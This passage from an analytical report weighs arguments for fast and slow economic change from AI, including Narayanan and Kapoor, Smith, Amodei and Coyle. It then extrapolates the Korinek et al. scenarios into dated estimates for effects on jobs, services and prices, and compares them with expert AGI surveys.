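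Moderna's main trial was fast because Covid was widespread. The trial needed about 150 cases among 30,000 volunteers to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated, and it reached that number within months. A disease that affects one person in 500 each year would produce only 60 cases a year in a group that size, so the same trial would take at least two and a half years.

Most drugs take far longer. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, found that between 2011 and 2020 the average drug took 10.5 years from its first human trial to approval, and only about 8% of drugs that started trials were approved. At that pace, a drug that AI designs today and that enters trials in 2028 would reach patients in about 2038. Drugs already in trials could arrive much sooner. Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, is one of the furthest along of the drugs that AI helped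 design from the start. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to go from a biological target to a candidate drug. In 2025 the company published the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients, and larger trials have to follow.

AI may do more good by picking better drug candidates than by picking them faster. If 16% of candidates succeeded in trials instead of 8%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. Patients would still wait about ten years for the first of them, but after that new medicines would arrive twice as often.

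New materials need factories and time. John Goodenough's group at Oxford found a key material for lithium-ion batteries in 1980, and Sony sold the first such batteries in 1991. A home battery charged once a day must survive 3,650 charges to last ten years. A laboratory that runs 12 charges a day needs ten months to test that, and can still miss damage that comes from age alone. In 2023 Google DeepMind predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. Somebody still has to make the promising ones, find out what they are good for and learn to produce them by the tonne.

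### What people still need

Cheap expertise also does little for a household that already has enough of what it produces. The economist Diane Coyle makes a similar argument in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). She writes that nearly all economic studies of AI cover how much more people could produce, and few cover what the extra production would be for. In her view, growth comes from meeting needs that people still have, so a problem stops driving growth once a technology has solved it.

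She gives the example of light. In the middle of the 19th century, a person had to work about three hours to buy an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late 20th century, it took less than half a second of work. That is a fall of more than 20,000-fold, but almost all the saving for a reader came early, because once an hour of light took only a minute's work to buy, less than a minute was left to save. Chatbots may be at a similar point for simple questions. A household that could already get its answers for 12 cents a month won't notice if the price falls another 13-fold.

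Coyle adds that electricity generation is only about 2% of British GDP today, and printing 0.5%. She expects AI's share to shrink similarly as it gets cheaper, while more of the economy's value comes from trust and human relationships. The prediction about relationships is a guess, as she more or less admits. Her point about shares is sounder, but a small share of GDP doesn't mean a small effect on daily life, as the disruption from a power cut shows.

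Coyle writes about needs and unsolved problems rather than products, but her argument implies that households would need things they can't buy now, as well as cheaper production of existing things. Housing, transport and food take up nearly two thirds of American household spending, and many families would say they also lack care for a child or an elderly parent. A theorem or a program can help with these needs only as part of something else, such as a cheaper way to build a house or a machine that can safely lift a frail person out of bed.

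## Whether more capable AI can remove the delays

Most of the delays described so far come from people and institutions. People who expect fast change mostly agree that similar delays held back electricity and the computer. But they think AI can do much of the slow work itself, which electric motors couldn't do. If they are right, the time earlier technologies took to spread is a poor guide to how soon AI will change ordinary people's lives.

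### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known case for slow change. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They argue that researchers have to find better methods, companies have to turn those into reliable products, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, so a breakthrough in a laboratory doesn't speed up the later ones.

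Narayanan and Kapoor compare chess with driving to show what limits AI products. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human in a few hours because it could play against itself and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because a mistake could kill somebody, so engineers could extend the tests only a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much valuable work to be more like driving. Much of firms' knowledge is also unwritten, so AI has to learn it on the job, sometimes separately in each firm.

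They predict the slowest change for tasks with serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individual people, such as which defendants will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They blame this largely on safety, since it is hard to anticipate how a complicated model will fail. But this is weaker evidence of delay than it looks, because an agency that keeps a simple formula because it works nearly as well isn't really lagging. In another article, they note that simple formulas sometimes provide most of the benefit of complex ones.

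Of the speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, the one on research methods has held up worst. They suggested that AI researchers concentrate on popular ideas, so progress may be slower than the number of papers implies. METR's time horizon has since been growing tenfold a year. But they wrote that their case would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, and later added that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt it, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on equipment from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising. They also find that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier computers had already made quick, which leaves the bottleneck unchanged.

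In slides for a talk, Narayanan predicts that generative AI will be used in most office work, as the internet is now. The internet ruined some professions and helped most others, and by his account it raised productivity only a little over a few decades. If AI follows that path, nearly everyone with a desk job would use it all day, but the test for jobs and pay might still not be met.

### How much extra intelligence can buy

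In 2026 the economist Noah Smith asked in his newsletter, Noahpinion, why life had changed so little when, in his view, machines were already smarter than people. One possible answer is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares gaining intelligence to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. Smith also quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who argues that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but can't produce new ones. On this view, reasoning is superb at mathematics, programming and most administration, where the gaps are smooth and answers are easy to check, but much less useful in a complicated world.

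Chaos also limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, it grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would therefore extend the forecast by only about 20 days, however clever the forecaster is.

But some apparent ceilings have turned out to be only the limits of what people could do. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy was stuck at around 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This year's mathematical proofs are another example. Neither example refutes Sosin, because people can check both the predicted shapes and the proofs.

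Smith thinks AI could raise productivity enormously without ever being much smarter than the smartest people. A country can add AI workers by building data centres faster than it can raise more people. AI might also exploit patterns too complicated for a person to grasp, as language models already do with language.

Smith's most useful point for timing is that AI might learn unwritten know-how. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how it does this, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread across its employees. If workers wore smart glasses and sensors, AI might learn these tricks and quickly test improvements. That would weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main reasons for expecting slow change, but Smith presents this only as a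 possibility and gives no example of a factory that has done it.

### AI that installs itself

AI might be adopted quickly because most homes need no new wiring or devices to use it, and people can give it instructions in ordinary language. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who have access to a product don't necessarily use it well, and the survey figures on depth of use support them.

The more serious claim is that AI can do the integration work. An agent could study the insurer's old database, interview the two employees who understand it, write the connecting software and train the staff. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of the dispute from Second Thoughts, suggests that AI might adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure jobs around them.

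Copying AI agents could save even more time. Suppose 1,000 firms each need a team of specialists for a year, and the country has 100 such teams. The last firms finish after ten years. If an AI agent can replace a team, 1,000 copies can start at once, and every firm finishes within a year even though no single project is faster. Queues like this probably explain part of the slow spread of earlier technologies, since engineers take years to train. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that firms guard their data, so what an agent learns at one insurer may not help at the next. That would slow each project, but firms still wouldn't have to wait for a team to become available.

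Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee and uses the same software as its colleagues. He also wrote that "the schlep will take longer than the unhobbling", meaning that the tedious work of fitting AI into firms will take longer than removing the handicaps that keep a model from working like an employee. *Counting Atoms*, a critic's blog, treats the line as an accidental admission that deployment is the real problem. Aschenbrenner concluded instead that if firms are still struggling to fit in older models when the drop-in worker arrives, they can skip those models, and the economic effect will come as a jump. This is clever but convenient, because several disappointing years would then fit the theory.

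Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a model in 2023 of how fast AI would go from being able to "readily" do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He gave about even odds that this would take less than three years. The model counted a task once a firm could profitably hand it to AI with under a year of engineering and reorganisation. The three-year estimate is therefore about when firms could automate, and firms may take much longer to do so. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that Davidson's results depend mostly on uncertain assumptions about automating research. They also treat the speed of diffusion as a separate question. A person can expect human-level AI within a few years and still think the economy won't be transformed until the 2040s or later.

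*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to comparing AI with electricity and the personal computer. It prefers comparisons with social media, search and the smartphone, which spread in years rather than decades, and argues that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions, not about AI. That is true but doesn't help date a visible change, which depends on both. The reply also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

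*AI is not a normal technology*, by the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing any task that models still can't do, then train models on the recordings. If this works, giving a job to AI would be much like hiring someone, and most of the integration problem would disappear. But firms would still have to wait for licences, as they do now however capable their employees are.

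### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is often cited as the leading believer in fast change. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) lists five limits on what intelligence can do alone: the speed of the outside world (cells and animals grow at their own pace), missing data, the inherent complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expected these to limit AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later.

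He still predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". Those 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, so if it arrives in 2027, they end between 2032 and 2037. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use this prediction as an example of the belief that superintelligence will obliterate every bottleneck. That seems unfair, because his essay lists five bottlenecks.

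Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026, as Sarma and colleagues report, he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. In another essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated his warning that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He accepted that large firms adopt AI slowly, but expected start-ups to help them or take their customers. His forecast is faster for office jobs than for medicine, which makes sense because office work involves fewer of his five limits.

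### The delays one at a time

More capable AI shortens data and software work the most. One engineer with Claude has already rewritten half a million lines of code in 11 days, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, but they still accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. But getting access to the data could take longer, because a security department has good reason to hesitate over a more capable agent that could do more damage.

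Checking becomes much faster when a computer can do it, as with code and proofs. Elsewhere, AI can find faults sooner, but somebody has to act on them. In 2018 Britain's health service introduced an algorithm to decide which patient should be offered each donated liver. It compared each patient's chance of surviving five years with and without the transplant. A patient group had warned in 2015 that this would count against young adults, who could gain decades of life. The algorithm also predicted that cancer would help patients on the waiting list live longer, so for three years patients with cancer rarely got livers through it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a 2022 revision fixed the cancer problem but kept the five-year limit. A capable AI could probably have found the cancer error in an afternoon by running the algorithm on simulated patients, but it couldn't have made officials listen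 to the warning about age that they had already received.

Proving that a better model is safe may even take longer, because rarer mistakes take more cases to measure. A company that replaces its model every few months may have to start collecting those cases again each time.

AI can quickly draft plans for reorganising a department, but managers still have to decide who loses a job, negotiate with staff and deal with the consequences. Firms should need less reorganisation to use an agent that can do a whole job than one that does a single step. But rapid progress also gives them a reason to wait. Suppose a redesign costs $10 million and saves $8 million a year. The firm gains $14 million if the redesign lasts three years, but loses $2 million if a new model makes it obsolete after one.

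More capable AI would do least to shorten the wait for permission. AI can prepare an application faster, and officials can use AI to read it, but the same tools let everyone submit more. Narayanan and Kapoor see this happening in legal services, where each side uses its gains to try to outdo the other. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AI as able to dissolve any human institution. Greater capability can also create new permission requirements. If a model could help people build weapons or break into computer systems, governments may restrict its release, and ordinary users would lose the benefits too.

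For physical work, better AI can steer robots and choose more informative experiments. But it can't make cells grow faster, and somebody has to build the robots. Smith notes that long-distance trucking employs slightly more Americans than a decade ago, although many people expected AI to replace truck drivers before it replaced mathematicians. He expects better batteries to help robots spread.

Trust is harder to predict. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day nearly a year after their release. Use rose sharply when OpenAI made GPT-5 switch to the thinking model automatically, so the earlier low use was partly due to a badly designed menu. People are more cautious when mistakes are serious. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, though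 better models may have sped this up since.

The table applies this to the imaginary insurer. The last column is a guess for an agent that could do any of the desk work.

| Step | Earlier estimate | With a much more capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a use and a budget | 6 to 12 months | 3 to 9 months |
| Connecting old records | 12 to 24 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Checking | 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
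| Redrawing jobs | 12 to 24 months | 9 to 18 months |
| Launching a new policy | 12 months | 6 to 9 months |
| Total, in sequence | 4½ to 7 years | 2¼ to 4½ years |

The delay falls by somewhat less than half. Connecting the records instantly would save only another three to six months, because budgets, winter storms, negotiations with staff and approval for the new policy take up most of the remaining time.

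### What would change each side's mind

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In support of slow change, the time AI saves the average American worker barely moved between the first two quarters, even though the models improved a great deal. Smith also sees decent but unremarkable productivity growth and no significant disruption to employment. In support of fast change, use of ChatGPT Enterprise sped up for old and new customers at the same time, though the study that found this measured the amount of text, not the work done.

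Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if that happened. But they also argued that no improvement in a system's design could remove the bottlenecks outside it. They decline to describe what they expect in 2035, so it isn't clear what evidence would show that they were wrong. Their prediction that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections is easier to test. If AI did beat them, extra intelligence would be more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor think, though few households would notice.

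Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking long timelines if AI completes multi-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. If METR's trend continues, AI could reach the software milestone in 2027. But both milestones measure what AI can do, so reaching them wouldn't show that firms adapt any faster.

A better test is how long ordinary firms take to change a job or a service after buying a capable agent. If firms with old databases and hundreds of employees routinely do it in under a year, the slow side should shorten its estimates, regardless of progress in the laboratories. If the time horizon keeps growing at its current pace, agents will manage tasks that take people about two working years by late 2028. If workers then still save less than 5% of their hours, employers still need as many of them, and firms built around AI still have few customers,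 the fast side would have to accept that something other than a lack of capability held AI back.

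## Turning the pieces into a range of dates

A forecaster has to combine the starting point, the rates of change and the delays without counting any of them twice. Most economists start with a single multiplication. It gives the size of AI's effect, not a date, but it shows which inputs matter most.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

If a task makes up 2% of the economy and AI cuts its cost by a quarter, the economy saves half a percent. The economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula in 2024 to estimate AI's effect over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it the same year with different inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows the two sets of inputs side by side.

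| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| All four multiplied | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The result is the rise in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The results differ by a factor of ten, even though no input differs by more than a factor of three.

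Acemoglu's forecast has barely changed since. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June that Acemoglu still expects a productivity gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated.

At least two of his inputs are out of date. The 23% comes from the study of image-analysis tasks, which assumed 2022 wages and custom-built systems, before prices collapsed. The 27% averages early experiments with call-centre staff and people doing writing tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute from finishing tasks faster, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by another 8%.

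Merali put these numbers into Acemoglu's formula, left out the 23% on the grounds that AI is now cheap, and got a gain of about 20% over a decade. That is too high because he multiplied by a 175% rise in output per worker instead of the cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much needs 64% less time for each task. Using 64% in the formula gives a gain of about 7%.

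His tasks also took only 20 to 60 minutes. For those that required several steps with other software, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7 on the analytical tasks, but people using AI averaged about 4.3 however good their model was. A better model may therefore add little to the quality of work until people stop rewriting what it produces.

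The first input depends heavily on how exposure is defined. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework, but counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

Workers report that AI saves about 2.2% of working hours. If all of that time went into extra output, productivity would be more than 1% higher, already above Acemoglu's total for the whole decade. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds only small effects on national productivity so far. Either workers overestimate the time they save, or much of that time produces nothing that statisticians count.

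### A model with dates in it

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem up in a way that accounts for timing. Its unit is the task instance, which is one performance of a task, such as one contract review. "Reach" ("affected mass" in the paper) is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay. "Diffusion" is the share of instances of those tasks that people or firms do with AI.

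For mid-2026, the researchers set reach at 0.14, based on what people use Claude for at work. They set diffusion at 0.10, a judgement based on Census data about firms. Multiplying the two gives 1.4% of all task instances. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and the researchers attach no probabilities to them.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
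| Diffusion | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Task instances done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of these that AI does outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
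| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Cognitive jobs here are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. Pay in the other jobs rises because cheap cognitive work makes them more valuable. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the model, gives the example of construction workers, who are in greater demand when faster designs and permits lead to more building projects.

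The pay figures are less certain than they look in the table. In the extreme scenario, if employers could cut cognitive workers' pay freely, it would fall by 42% and hardly any of those workers would be unemployed. If pay were very rigid, it would end up slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be out of work. In the substantial scenario, if investors are slower to add computers and other equipment, the average wage ends up 1.6% lower than without AI instead of 2.1% higher.

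Even in the extreme scenario, faster research due to AI makes the economy's stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. In the model, AI raises research spending by the same percentage as it raises GDP, new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate, and the benefits build up over decades. The model omits the possibility that research makes AI itself better at automating work. Korinek and colleagues say their figure is probably a lower bound.

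The model comes from the institute of Anthropic, which sells AI. But the institute's economists asked outside critics, including Acemoglu, for comments and published some of their objections. Reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible.

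That last objection seems right. American workers report using AI during 6.3% of their working hours, more than the 4% of task instances the modest scenario reaches in 2030. The measures differ, since workers may have a chatbot open for an hour but use it for only part of that hour's work, and the model's starting value counts assistive use at half weight. But the gap is large enough to suggest the model starts too low.

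### What 10,980 Americans expect

In August, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expects AI to reach that level on six of them by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40% of the work it can do. About 30% of respondents think AI saves no time, even on a task that suits it.

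The researchers ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every part. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. These figures come from the model, with several settings borrowed from the substantial scenario, and nobody in the survey forecast them.

Cognitive workers also expect AI to be able to do much less of their own work than of knowledge work in general. Based on answers about the eight tasks, the median worker thinks AI will be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030, but the same group puts the figure at 27% for their own working hours. Using 27% would lower reach to about 0.17, below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, or they may know things about those jobs that the eight tasks don't cover.

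### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also doesn't count the value of what people do with AI at home, so it can't show when the test for services would be met, and it helps little with the test for goods, prices and free time. It assumes no new policies, such as limits on data centres or help for people who lose their jobs. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds that the model excludes the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, causing layoffs elsewhere.

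### Extending the curves past 2030

In the rest of this section, everything after 2030 is this report's extrapolation, not a result from the paper. It extends the model's logistic curves to estimate when diffusion passes one half.

On a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, the odds, *d*/(1 − *d*), grow by the same factor every year. Diffusion of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9, so they have to grow ninefold to reach one half. In the substantial scenario, diffusion goes from 0.10 to 0.40 in three and a half years, and the odds go from 1/9 to 2/3, a sixfold rise. The time to reach one half is therefore

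3.5 × ln 9 / ln 6 = 4.3 years,

counted from mid-2026. The other scenarios work the same way.

| | Growth in the odds by 2030 | Years to reach one half | Date | Share of all task instances done with AI by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 13.5-fold | 3.0 | Mid-2029 | 23% |
| Substantial | 6-fold | 4.3 | Late 2030 | 17% |
| Modest | 2.25-fold | 9.5 | End of 2035 | 16% |

The last column multiplies diffusion by reach. Reach follows its own logistic curve towards 62%, the share of all task instances that are cognitive work. When diffusion passes one half, people still do more than three quarters of all task instances without AI.

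The substantial path is the most plausible of the three, though not by much. The hours workers already spend with AI are evidence against the modest path. The extreme path requires diffusion to rise sixfold in three and a half years, but the time workers say AI saves them hardly changed in the first half of 2026. Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep exploding, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* they list other conditions that would all have to hold for that kind of growth, such as automation spreading quickly across the whole economy and people continuing to spend heavily on whatever AI produces.

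The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States is moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase" in which the results appear, though he wants to see several more periods of growth first. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

The paths should be easier to tell apart by the start of 2028, when AI would be doing about 2%, 4% or 7% of task instances. Since surveys measure AI use differently, the growth is more useful than the level. If the share of working hours spent with AI grew from today's 6.3% in proportion to the share of task instances, it would reach about 10%, 17% or 34%.

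### From diffusion to jobs and pay

The insurer in the earlier example had to find a use for AI, connect it, check it, redesign jobs and launch a new product. Diffusion already includes the first three steps, because a claim counts as handled with AI only once the system works. Only the time needed to redesign jobs should be added, which is about one to two years, or nine to 18 months with much more capable agents. The model omits this delay because it assumes employers adjust the number of workers they want as soon as AI takes over a task.

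The test for jobs and pay needs one worker in ten to be affected within five years. To estimate how many have to leave cognitive work, let *x* be the share of human work that disappears:

*x* = *m* × *d* × [1 − *ρψ* − (1 − *ψ*)*e*^(−*a*/2)]

Here *m* is reach, *d* is diffusion, *ψ* is the share of AI's work that it does outright, *ρ* is the number of new human tasks for each one automated, and *a* is the productivity gain in logarithms. The bracket subtracts the new tasks and the work people still do with AI's help. Other jobs start with 37.6% of workers, and once a share *x* of the work has gone, they need a share of 37.6%/(1 − *x*).

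In the substantial scenario, *m* × *d* reaches about 0.37 in mid-2033 and the bracket is about 0.62, so *x* is 0.23. Other jobs then need 49% of workers, so about 11% of the workforce has had to leave cognitive work. Roughly 1% had left by mid-2028, so about one worker in ten has moved in the five years since. Adding one to two years for redesigning jobs gives mid-2034 to mid-2035.

Rising pay could bring the date forward. If pay in other jobs keeps rising in proportion to the work AI does, by about spring 2031 it will be 10% higher than it would have been without AI. With the same delay, the test would be met in 2032 or 2033, mostly because electricians and care workers would get raises. The model behind this estimate assumes that everyone outside cognitive work earns the same wage, so it's better to treat these dates as the early end of a range.

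In the extreme scenario, one worker in ten would have to leave cognitive work by mid-2029, and the delay moves the date to 2030. The modest scenario never meets the test, because even if AI eventually helped with all cognitive work, only about 9% of workers would have to leave it, and that would take decades.

### From diffusion to services and goods

The services test is met when half of households have used a new AI service in the past year instead of an appointment, a course or a paid adviser. In mid-2025, 4.5% of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months instead of hiring a person. Perhaps one household in ten would have qualified by mid-2026, since the test covers a full year and also counts skipped appointments and courses, and use has grown since the survey.

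That 10% is a guess, but it happens to match the model's starting value for diffusion. If households change as fast as workplaces, the three curves give the same dates as before: mid-2029, late 2030 and the end of 2035. If a third of households never have a problem that advice alone can solve, the middle date moves to early 2032. If, in addition, only 5% of households qualified in 2026, it moves to the second half of 2033.

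These dates include no delay for licensing, because chatbots need no permission to give advice. If people want a service that can also prescribe or represent them, the wait is longer. Permission for minor treatment or routine legal help could take three to ten years from 2026, and households might then need another five or six years to adopt the service, as they did with the smartphone. Taking the longest estimate for each step gives 2042.

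The test for goods, prices and free time can be met in any of three ways, and none looks likely to happen soon. To give the average adult an extra half hour of free time a day, the roughly 60% of American adults who have jobs would each have to gain 350 minutes a week, almost seven times what workers say AI saves them now. They would also have to take that time as free time, but fewer than one in ten Danish chatbot users took any of their saved time as breaks or leisure. If workers took only a tenth of their saved time as free time, they would need to save 58 hours a week, more than most of them work. The average adult will probably not gain the extra half hour until working weeks get shorter or machines do housework.

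Prices have a similar problem. If labour is 60% of what a service costs, halving the price requires cutting the labour cost by five sixths. In the extreme scenario, by 2030 AI cuts the labour cost of the tasks it does by 55%. If that gain kept growing at the same pace, the cut would reach five sixths in about 2040. Rising wages could bring the date forward by a few years, since the test measures prices relative to wages.

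That leaves a new household product, such as a robot that can clean a kitchen or glasses that people wear all day. If a good one goes on sale in 2028 and spreads like the smartphone, half of households could own it by 2034. If it arrives in the early 2030s and spreads like the microwave, it won't reach half of households until after 2050. For the middle case, it seems reasonable to assume that it arrives in 2030 and takes 10 to 15 years to spread, but this is the weakest estimate of the three.

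| Test | Extreme path | Substantial path | Modest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and pay | 2030 | 2032 to 2035 | Never |
| Services | 2029 to 2031 | 2031 to 2033 | 2036 to 2042 |
| Goods, prices and free time | 2034 to 2040 | 2040 to 2045 | After 2050 |

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows when one worker in ten would have had to leave cognitive work within five years, as one input of the substantial path is changed at a time. The dates don't include the delay for redesigning jobs, and they ignore changes in pay.

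| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | Mid-2033 |
| Diffusion starts at 0.20 instead of 0.10 | Late 2032 |
| Diffusion grows a third more slowly | Spring 2036 |
| AI does 90% of its tasks outright, not 75% | Late 2032 |
| AI does 50% of its tasks outright | Never (peaks at about 9%) |
| No new human tasks appear | Early 2032 |
| One new human task appears for every two automated | Never (peaks at about 8%) |

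Doubling the starting value, the number that surveys disagree about most, moves the date by less than a year. What firms do with AI makes a much larger difference. If AI helps people with half of its tasks instead of a quarter, or if new work appears about as fast as it has in recent decades, the share of workers who have to change occupation falls just short of the test's one-in-ten threshold. The test fails partly because of where that threshold was set, since a world in which 9% had to change would feel much the same. Still, these results are a good reason to watch new job titles and the balance between automating and augmenting more closely than the number of people using AI.

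The calculation also assumes that demand for a task grows only half as fast as its cost falls. If cheaper legal or design work led people to buy far more of it, cognitive employment could hold steady or even grow, as has happened in radiology with cheaper scans.

### Mistakes that move the date

The most common mistake is to confuse how many people use AI with how much they use it. About 45% of American workers use AI for their jobs, but entering 0.45 instead of 0.10 in the curve for substantial use puts diffusion past one half before the end of 2026, four years too early.

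People who expect slow change more often count the same delay twice. If a forecaster takes mid-2033 from the table and adds the insurer's full four and a half to seven years, the jobs date becomes 2038 to 2040. But the curve already includes most of those years, which are why it rises slowly. Adding a licensing delay to a curve based on what households already do without permission is the same mistake.

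Treating time saved on one task as time saved on the whole job also gives dates that are too early. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* gives the example of software developers, whose meetings don't get shorter when they code faster.

Some disagreements come from mixing up time periods. Acemoglu's 0.66% covers ten years, while the modest scenario's 0.7% covers six. The MIT Stone Center converts them to 0.07 and 0.12 percentage points a year, so the modest scenario is nearly twice as fast.

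Growth rates are also easy to misjudge. Moll and Imas suggest first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the yearly rate. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in that time, which sounds like a revolution. To become ten times as rich, they would need growth of 16.6% a year, and a forecaster who predicts that should be able to say what people would spend the money on.

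## Checking the result against published forecasts

The most plausible path in the previous section meets the three tests between 2031 and 2045. Published forecasts of AI's effects range from 2026 to well past 2050. Many of them are for a different event, such as a laboratory milestone, so they neither support nor contradict the 2031 to 2045 range.

### What a forecast puts a date on

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of several hundred AI experts. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To meet the survey's strict standard for AGI, AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 date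 is for a capability, so it doesn't show when households would notice a change.

Panellists also named a year on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. On that assumption, they gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2050 and a 75% chance before 2065. The overall chance passes 50% when the conditional chance passes 62.5% (0.5/0.8), around 2057.

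Strictly, the question was whether most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar wording in 2025, when it asked what share of panellists would describe progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate can still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute changed the text after readers objected, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

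The date people answered also matters. On 20 April 2026, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

### What economists expect

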